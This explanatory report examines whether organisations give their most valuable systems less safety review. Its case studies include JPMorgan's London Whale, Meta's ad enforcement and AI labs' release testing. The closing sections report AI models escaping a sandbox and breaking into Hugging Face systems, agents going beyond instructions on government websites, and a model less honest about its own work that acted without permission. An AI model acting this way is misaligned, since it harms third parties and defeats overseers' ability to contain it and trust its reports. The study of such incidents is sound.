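Suppose a software team tests its first release for 20 days, then cuts testing by 10% after each release without trouble. No single cut is more than two days, but the eleventh release gets only seven days of testing. Even if every release carried a 3% chance of serious failure, the team would have a 74% chance of getting through the first ten without one.

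Extra layers of protection can make the drift harder to notice. If a system has several defences, breaking one has no visible effect while the others hold. The risk one person can safely take then depends on what people elsewhere have already done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, the timetable and the berth had all helped make the accident possible, but the people who made them worked in different departments and couldn't see the combined effect. Rasmussen thought preventing the final mistake in such a case would probably only postpone the accident.

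Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would help much, because people tend to adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns help, but only while they continue. He thought the most promising remedy was to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them practise near it.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* used a computer simulation to reproduce the drift Rasmussen described. The simulation shows that the forces in his model are enough to produce drift, but not how often they do so in real organisations. Rasmussen's own evidence comes largely from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it has the sampling problem Geddes identified. His model is also hard to prove wrong, since a believer can always say that a safe organisation hasn't reached the boundary yet. It does make one prediction that matters for valuable AI systems,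 which is that stronger pressure to save time or money should produce faster drift, even if nobody asks for an exemption.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2bn on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. A London trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the "London Whale". The fullest accounts are two 2013 reports, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and another by the bank's own management task force. They record almost day by day how a risk limit stopped working, though the case didn't involve AI.

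The trades belonged to the Chief Investment Office, a unit that invested the bank's spare deposits. Its credit portfolio grew from $4bn to $51bn in net face value during 2011. Late that year, the unit made about $400m on a bet that some companies would default. The bank then told the unit to reduce its risky assets. Selling them would have been expensive, so the traders bought more derivatives meant to offset the ones they held. By the end of March 2012, the portfolio had reached $157bn.

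One of JPMorgan's main controls was a limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. The bank set the estimate so that losses should exceed it on about one trading day in 20. In mid-January, the investment office went over its limit of $95m and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125m. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved an increase in the bank-wide limit to $140m until 31 January.

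The investment office was already working on a new model to calculate value at risk. A mathematician in London was building it, and he reported to the manager of the traders whose risk it would measure. The task force found that he had never built such a model before and had too little support. The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste figures from one to the next.

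One of the spreadsheets contained an error. To calculate how much a rate had changed, it should have divided the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The model therefore understated the market's volatility by about half. The task force thought the error had lowered the risk figure, though it couldn't say by exactly how much.

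The bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, had to approve the model. The investment office pressed the group to hurry. The task force found signs that the group had sped up its review and might have been readier to overlook problems as a result. The model received little testing against past results. The group approved it on 30 January, the day before the temporary limit expired. It did so on the understanding that the investment office would automate the spreadsheets, but the office never automated them.

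The investment office's value at risk fell by about half overnight. This ended the breach and gave the traders room to take on more risk, although they hadn't sold anything. In April, the bank told investors that the unit's average value at risk for the first quarter had been $67m. In May, it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129m.

Other controls gave warnings in the meantime. From January to April, the investment office breached its risk limits more than 330 times, according to the Senate report. In February, another measure suggested that the portfolio could lose $6.3bn in a year, very close to the eventual loss. A senior risk manager in the unit dismissed the result as "garbage". The head of the investment office did not order the traders to stop until late March.

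Regulators had several chances to look more closely. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York planned reviews of the investment office in 2008 and 2010, and another Federal Reserve team recommended a full examination in 2009. None took place, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014). The New York Fed had other priorities and too few staff, and it lost much of its knowledge of the unit in a 2011 reorganisation. It also didn't discuss its concerns with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's primary regulator. The inspector general couldn't say whether an examination would have found the weaknesses. The OCC did learn of the January breaches and of the new model that would end them, but it asked few questions, according to the Senate report.

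### Which escape routes did the bank use?

JPMorgan used three escape routes in about two weeks. Dimon's temporary increase worked as a waiver, and the hurried approval of the new model amounted to shortened testing. Using the new model changed the rule, which was easy to miss because the bank kept a limit in place but changed how it measured the risk. The bank also did something close to reclassification by describing the portfolio as a hedge, meaning protection against losses elsewhere. Senate investigators found that it couldn't document what the portfolio was hedging.

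The bank's own account needs some caution because, as Gandel (2013) pointed out in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, the task force's conclusions about Dimon matched those he had already reached about himself. Its findings about the spreadsheets are easier to trust, since they embarrassed the bank. JPMorgan Chase had already admitted in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that scrutiny of the investment office hadn't kept up as the portfolio changed. That lag fits Rasmussen's model, in which controls fall behind the activity they are meant to contain.

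JPMorgan had $2.4tn in assets, paid for the loss itself and still earned $21.3bn that year. Shavell's explanation for carelessness, that a firm can't pay for all the harm it might cause, therefore doesn't fit this case. The bank had good reason to want an accurate risk figure. But the traders and their managers, who stood to lose most from an immediate order to cut their positions, were the ones asking for the new model. A company that would gain from a careful review can still get a poor one if the staff who would lose from a delay can put pressure on the reviewers.

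### Organisations that seem to resist

Pressure does not always weaken safety review. At busy times, an aircraft carrier launches or lands a plane about once a minute, on a crowded deck with a mostly very young crew. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley began studying carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station to find out why they had so few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations.

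In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), La Porte and Paula Consolini described what these organisations had in common. Leaders treated safety as part of the job and paid for extra staff and spare equipment. Staff trained constantly. In quiet periods the ordinary chain of command applied, but when work became intense, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant skill. Air traffic controllers gathered behind a busy colleague to help watch for trouble. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor could stop a landing.

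The psychologist Karl Weick explained that such organisations can't rely on trial and error to learn, because the first error may be a disaster, so they use simulations and stories about near misses instead. In a story that Weick and his colleagues retold, a sailor on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck. Officers sent every plane in the air to bases on land until the crew had found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a formal ceremony. At NASA, by contrast, an engineer who wanted to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

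The political scientist Scott Sagan tested these ideas on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The armed forces met most of the conditions on the Berkeley list, and no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. But Sagan found a long series of close calls in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, an airfield in Wisconsin received the alarm as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

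Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly connected. Backup devices add complexity, and in this case a safety alarm caused the danger. Sagan also found that units had reasons to hide or play down their near misses, which makes it much harder to learn from them. So an organisation with an excellent safety record may have been lucky, and its own reports may not show this. La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had described how some organisations worked and had never promised that others could avoid accidents by copying them.

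Nancy Leveson and colleagues raised a different objection in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Aircraft carriers in peacetime can cancel flights, and air traffic controllers can keep planes on the ground, so safety conflicts less with their main goal than it does elsewhere. This is probably the most important qualification for a question about losses from delay, because a controller who holds a plane for an hour doesn't bear the airline's lost revenue. The Berkeley researchers also had a sampling problem, because they chose organisations for their success. Their studies still show that people can work under great time pressure for years without abandoning safety, at least where stopping is allowed and the person who stops things doesn't bear the loss.

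### What carries over to AI

Vaughan believes that normalised deviance happens well beyond risky engineering, citing drug use in professional sport and the collapse of the energy company Enron. AI has the features that mattered most at NASA. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle that NASA declared "operational" after four flights, and it came back with so many anomalies that one more didn't stand out. A general-purpose model also produces plenty of strange behaviour, most of it harmless. If its developer has released earlier models with the same oddity and nothing went wrong, reviewers may treat it as normal.

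Rasmussen's observation that technology was changing faster than management, and management faster than law, also seems to apply to AI. US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules. AI companies replace their leading models far more often than that, so reviewers may never see the same system long enough to learn its limits.

The London Whale case applies most directly when a company uses its own tests to decide whether a system has crossed a danger threshold. The tests then serve the same purpose as the value-at-risk model, and the people who want to launch may be able to choose or redesign them, as in the "benchmark shopping" that *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes.

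The remedies carry over less well. Rasmussen insisted that each type of hazard needs its own analysis, because controls that work for one may not work for another. Engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring in thousandths of an inch, but no comparable measurement shows how close a general-purpose model is to causing a catastrophe, so it is hard to show staff where the boundary is. The carrier crews' methods also depend on repetition. They handle similar planes thousands of times and see at once when a landing goes wrong. A hospital that uses the same scan-reading system for years could come close to this if it checked the results against later diagnoses. A developer releasing a model with new abilities lacks that repetition and would have to rely more on simulations and on studying near misses, as Weick suggested.

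Drift also makes it harder to measure whether valuable AI systems get too little review, because an organisation's own rule is a useful benchmark only if it hasn't changed. Comparing this year's testing with last year's could make each small cut look trivial, as it did for the team that went from 20 days to seven. A researcher would need the earliest version of the rule, along with every waiver and every change in how the organisation measured the risk.

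## Do companies that use AI go easier on their most profitable uses?

Comparing valuable and minor uses of AI within one company would hold its managers, rules and habits constant, but companies rarely publish the records needed to do this. The best public evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, because journalists obtained its internal documents and an oversight body questioned it about how it treated prominent users.

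Most of this evidence is about automated moderation, in which software flags posts and advertisements that seem to break Meta's rules. Meta was deciding whether to act against a customer, not whether an AI system was safe to launch. The evidence applies to the approval of AI systems by analogy, because it shows how a company applies a safety rule when enforcing the rule costs it money.

### Scam advertisements

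A November 2025 Reuters investigation, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, examined how Meta handled advertisers it suspected of fraud. According to a 2024 internal document, a small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it. Some bigger spenders, known as "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

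Large advertisers run more ads, so the strike counts alone don't prove that Meta tolerated a higher rate of fraud from them. If a small advertiser ran 100 ads and a large one ran 10,000, eight strikes would be 8% of the small advertiser's ads, and 500 would be 5% of the large one's. But 500 fraudulent ads can reach many more victims than eight, so it is hard to see how the higher allowance protects users.

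According to a February 2025 document, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would lose the company more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135m. Meta was earning about $3.5bn every six months from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk, so the team could have removed at most 4% of that business before reaching the limit. Legitimate advertisements blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit.

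Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the documents gave a selective view. Meta had estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16bn, would come from scams and banned goods. Stone called this estimate rough and said it included many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a newer figure. He said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta also acted against some large advertisers, removing four fraudulent campaigns that had been bringing in $67m a month.

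The clearest comparison comes from China, where Meta sells most of its ads through 11 large agencies. When software flagged an ad bought through one of these agencies, Meta left it running until a person checked it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025, staff examined 800 accounts that had placed $28m of rule-breaking ads in the previous month. More than three-quarters of that spending came from accounts with this protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and another replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8m of the $28m, and wanted to check first that colleagues working on ad growth wouldn't object. Meta told Reuters that these numbers weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

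In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut banned advertisements' share of the company's Chinese revenue from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. An internal document linked the decision to pause the team's work to a "follow-up" from the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

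This strongly supports the pressure claim, because staff gave revenue as the reason for holding back. It also gives some support to the inversion claim, because accounts that came through Meta's most valuable partners faced weaker enforcement than ordinary accounts.

Like JPMorgan in the London Whale case, Meta could easily have paid for its mistakes. It expected penalties of up to $1bn, and according to a November 2024 document, its income from the legally riskier scam advertisements would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. A firm with ample assets can therefore still avoid paying for most of the harm it causes, if regulators and courts charge it for only a small part.

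That may be changing. In October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams, after suits by the Consumer Federation of America and California's Santa Clara County (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). The European Commission then accused Meta of failing to properly assess or reduce the risk of scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It could fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be almost $11bn at the rate Meta was earning in early 2025. Meta "firmly" rejected the preliminary findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny (*EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026).

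### Extra review for prominent accounts

Cross-check is a Meta programme that gives selected accounts extra protection from mistaken enforcement. Meta needs something like it because, in 2022, it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. These figures come from the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. Meta set up the board to review its content decisions.

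When Meta finds that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, it normally removes the post. A post from an account on the cross-check list stays up while regional staff review it. If they also find a violation, it stays up while a specialist team decides, and difficult cases can go on to senior executives. A post can go through up to five reviews, and the process stops as soon as one reviewer finds no violation.

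This favours the listed account even if every reviewer is careful. Suppose each reviewer mistakenly clears 10% of the rule-breaking posts they see. After the initial flag, a rule-breaking post has a 19% chance of getting through if two more people review it and a 34% chance if four do.

Decisions took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. Posts get most of their views while they are new, so a late removal does little good. A Brazilian football star posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, and it had 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram before Meta took it down, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

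Meta's most prominent users therefore got more review than anyone else. A researcher who counted hours of checking would have concluded that the inversion claim failed here. But rule-breaking posts stayed up during the extra review, which gave them longer to spread, and the public bore the harm from the delay.

Meta told the board that it wanted to protect voices such as journalists in war zones, but the board found that business interests did more to shape the programme. Meta considered how much an account spent on advertising and how senior an executive would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. However, the lists also included governments and news organisations, and Meta gave the board only limited data about who was on them.

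The strongest defence of cross-check is that many flags were wrong. Reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of flagged posts from listed accounts, depending on the period. But ordinary users had a similar problem. An algorithm selected posts from any account that seemed to deserve a second look, and reviewers cleared 70% to 80% of those they reached. But they had to review listed accounts first, and if nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. Meta also couldn't show the board that cross-check decisions were more accurate than its normal ones.

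Meta agreed to clear the backlog and, where possible, to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed in the public interest. It said it already removed some extremely harmful posts while they awaited review. It refused to label the listed accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets. It also said past violations alone weren't enough reason to take an account off the list.

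Meta's cross-check program fits the shortfall claim best. A harmful post from an account with 100 million followers warrants faster action than the same post from an account with 50 followers, but Meta acted more slowly on posts from the high-profile accounts in the program.

### Automated review of Meta's own products

Meta's reviews of its own products are closer to the approval of an AI system, since they cover changes to its algorithms as well as new features. Until 2025, human assessors had to approve an update before it went out to billions of users. For *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments.

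Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to ask for a human review. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

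If the process works as Meta describes, it is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that a company needs more AI to be both fast and careful, but that people still need to check the results. An instant answer also nearly eliminates delay, so teams have little reason to seek an exemption.

The weak point is that product teams help decide whether their own projects are low-risk. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. A team that would lose a lot by waiting has a reason to describe its project as routine, and it can reclassify the project this way without having to persuade anybody. Meta says it audits the automated decisions.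 The value of the arrangement probably depends on how often those audits overrule a team whose product is already making money.

Meta has since gone further. In October 2025, it cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, telling staff that automation meant "we don't need as many roles", according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Meta wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that it handles tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and that AI fills in documents that experts used to spend hours on. By June 2026, it was also reportedly planning to shift more of its human review of posts and advertisements to language models by the end of the year (MediaPost, *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review*, 2026).

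The change at Meta shows pressure for speed across the whole company, and it gives the teams with the most to lose from delay more control over their own review. But none of this shows that profitable products get an easier review than minor ones, and Meta has published no figures comparing the two.

### Uber's fatal test drive

Two older cases involve AI systems whose failures put lives at risk, though neither allows a comparison with a less valuable system at the same company.

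On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so failed to predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden stops. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

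That left the human operator, who was watching a video on a phone. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn. The board also found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and supervised its operators poorly. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety management and Arizona's lack of oversight among the contributing factors.

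Uber later put a second person back in the cars and left Volvo's braking on. It sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in a deal announced in December 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The crash is good evidence that oversight was inadequate, but much weaker evidence that the project's value was the reason, since Uber may have managed safety just as badly on less valuable projects.

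### The Epic sepsis model

Epic supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals. It also offered them a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs before they go on sale, but it did not review this model before Epic began selling it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In pairs of one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the sepsis patient the higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, and chance would give 50%. At the alert level tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.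 Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the model to their own patients. In 2022, it released a redesigned version that hospitals could train on their own data.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from FDA review. Among other conditions, doctors must be able to check the basis for the software's advice themselves. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software that raises an alarm about a condition such as sepsis counts as a medical device. In 2024, the agency authorised a sepsis tool made by Prenosis. In January 2026, it relaxed parts of the guidance, including for some software that gives doctors a single recommendation.

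The sepsis model was used on many patients with little independent testing, which fits the shortfall claim. But the legal exemption depends on what software does, so a product's popularity doesn't affect whether it qualifies. A more likely explanation for the lack of testing is that each hospital would have paid the full cost of a proper test while most of the benefit went to other hospitals. That problem gets worse as more hospitals use a product, even if its maker never asks for lighter treatment.

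### AI that employees use without approval

Some of the AI that companies review least may also be the least valuable. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a team led by Nicole Gillespie at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it against their employer's rules, such as by putting company information into public tools. More than half had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own.

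Many of these uses save only a few minutes on an email or a summary, so employees have little reason to wait a week for permission. They can skip review without lawyers or a waiver because their managers don't know about these uses. The survey didn't measure the value or risk of each use, and pasting a confidential contract into a public chatbot could do serious damage. Still, the survey is evidence against the inversion claim for companies as a whole. If minor uses go unnoticed and the most valuable ones get special treatment, the closest review may fall on systems in the middle, which are big enough for managers to notice but not profitable enough for anyone to seek an exemption.

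## Do AI labs test less when a release matters more?

Each frontier model an AI developer tests is usually more capable and more valuable than the last. If value reduces review, testing should get shorter or easier as models improve. From 2022 to early 2025, most of the public evidence about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fits that pattern. In the second half of 2026, however, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic held back models that were probably worth far more than the ones OpenAI had rushed.

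The number of cases on each side means little. Most reports of rushed testing came from employees, often anonymously, while the companies announced most of the delays themselves. Neither group has much reason to publicise a release where testing took as long as planned.

### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and builds products on its models. The two companies have a joint Deployment Safety Board. In 2023, Microsoft said the board reviewed powerful models before their first release, and it listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through this process.

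But in 2022, Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing without the board's clearance. *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Madhyamam's summary of a New Yorker investigation, reports that nobody told the users and that OpenAI had advised against the test. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes signs that the chatbot had serious problems there months before its launch in the West.

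OpenAI's directors struggled to find out what the safety board had approved. That winter, chief executive Sam Altman told them it had cleared three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had cleared only one. Altman also didn't tell them about the Indian test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey.

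The episode shows that a company could ignore a review board it had helped set up. It is weak evidence about whether more valuable deployments get less oversight, because it doesn't show why Microsoft skipped the approval or whether it also skipped it for less important tests.

### One week for GPT-4o

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for a new model, GPT-4o. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework for safety. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Testers then fitted the evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week, although employees complained. These details come from a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted.

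OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

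The fallback was a good idea because OpenAI could have kept its launch date without releasing a version that failed. Even with this preparation, the team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have limited time to study them. Rehearsals can help a team run tests faster, but people still need time to work out what a strange result means.

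This is a clear case of shortened testing, because the launch date determined how long the tests could take. Employees expected the model to pass anyway, so longer tests might not have changed the decision.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, but testers of a new model, o3, got only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources thought OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that one tester called the change "reckless".

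A tester also said that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. This is almost exactly the inversion claim, applied to models from the same developer.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. That could explain some of the change. GPT-4 was a big step up from earlier models, so testers had to invent many of their methods, which later teams could reuse. GPT-4 is also an odd example of caution, because its six months of testing overlapped with Microsoft's unapproved trial in India.

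Outsiders couldn't easily check OpenAI's defence. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the cuts, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. A former employee told Obsolete that even from inside OpenAI, it was hard to tell what the company had promised and whether it had kept those promises. For outsiders to verify the defence, OpenAI would have to publish which tests it ran on each model, how long they took and the results.

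### Missing and late safety documents

Developers usually publish some test results in a document called a system card or model card. In 2025, several important models came out without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

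Google and OpenAI both justified the missing document by putting the model in a category that didn't need one, which resembles reclassification. The GPT-4.1 case doesn't fit the inversion claim, since OpenAI argued that a less capable model needed less paperwork. People were using these models before outsiders could read the test results, though a late document doesn't prove that the tests were late.

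Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4 than xAI had been. Its cloud service, Azure, sells access to other developers' models. Early in 2025, chief executive Satya Nadella had hurried R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through testing and onto Azure. But Çıtak (2025) reports in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* that after Microsoft's red team, which attacks models to find their faults, reported "ugly" results for Grok 4, the company at first offered it only to selected customers.

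### OpenAI slows Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then let the work resume piece by piece.

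A few weeks later, early tests of a different unreleased model, Astra, showed a large jump in hacking ability. On 6 August, OpenAI's experts decided they couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed work on a model over its hacking ability.

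OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used.

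The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level but judged the safeguards good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI again paused training of its latest models in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

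On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

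The best counterexample to the claim that valuable models escape review is OpenAI's Astra 6.1, a valuable model whose release the company cancelled weeks before launch because of its own tests. The timing was bad for business. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the news broke the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

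OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. That is a gap of about $12.5bn a year, or $240m a week. Insiders mostly blamed the disappointing debut of a later model, GPT-6.2, so the cancellation probably explains only part of the gap, if any.

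OpenAI also limited its losses. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. It also plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so the work of training that base model hasn't been wasted. Cancelling a release must be easier for a company that has other new products to sell.

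### Anthropic's delays

In June 2026, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. Dianne Penn, a head of product management there, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic acted because of what the model could do, without waiting for an accident. It presumably lost some sales to customers who wanted the full version.

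But when OpenAI paused work in August, Anthropic didn't pause. It had just published a 186-page report arguing that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards.

By the end of November, Anthropic had changed course. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as intended. No security incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new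 essay*.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gave a median estimate that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

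The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run should start with better methods and make up much of the lost time. The company might lose six weeks of sales from the new model even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. The delay could still help, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft whenever the model arrives.

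A smaller promise may slow AI progress more. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research better ones. Lifland and colleagues estimate that doing this throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead to do what it thought was right. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does this but says it doesn't always. Outsiders can't tell how often it does unless Anthropic publishes a list of the releases it considered delaying but didn't.

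### What more testing time can reveal

A shorter test can catch as much as a longer one if testers run more tasks each week. Suppose a model breaks into an off-limits system in one of every 10,000 tasks. If testers run 5,000 tasks a week, a one-week test has a 39% chance of catching this, while a six-month test would almost certainly catch it. If automation lets them run 130,000 tasks a week, they can do six months of the old testing in one week. OpenAI's defence of its faster tests could therefore be right for problems that testers know how to look for.

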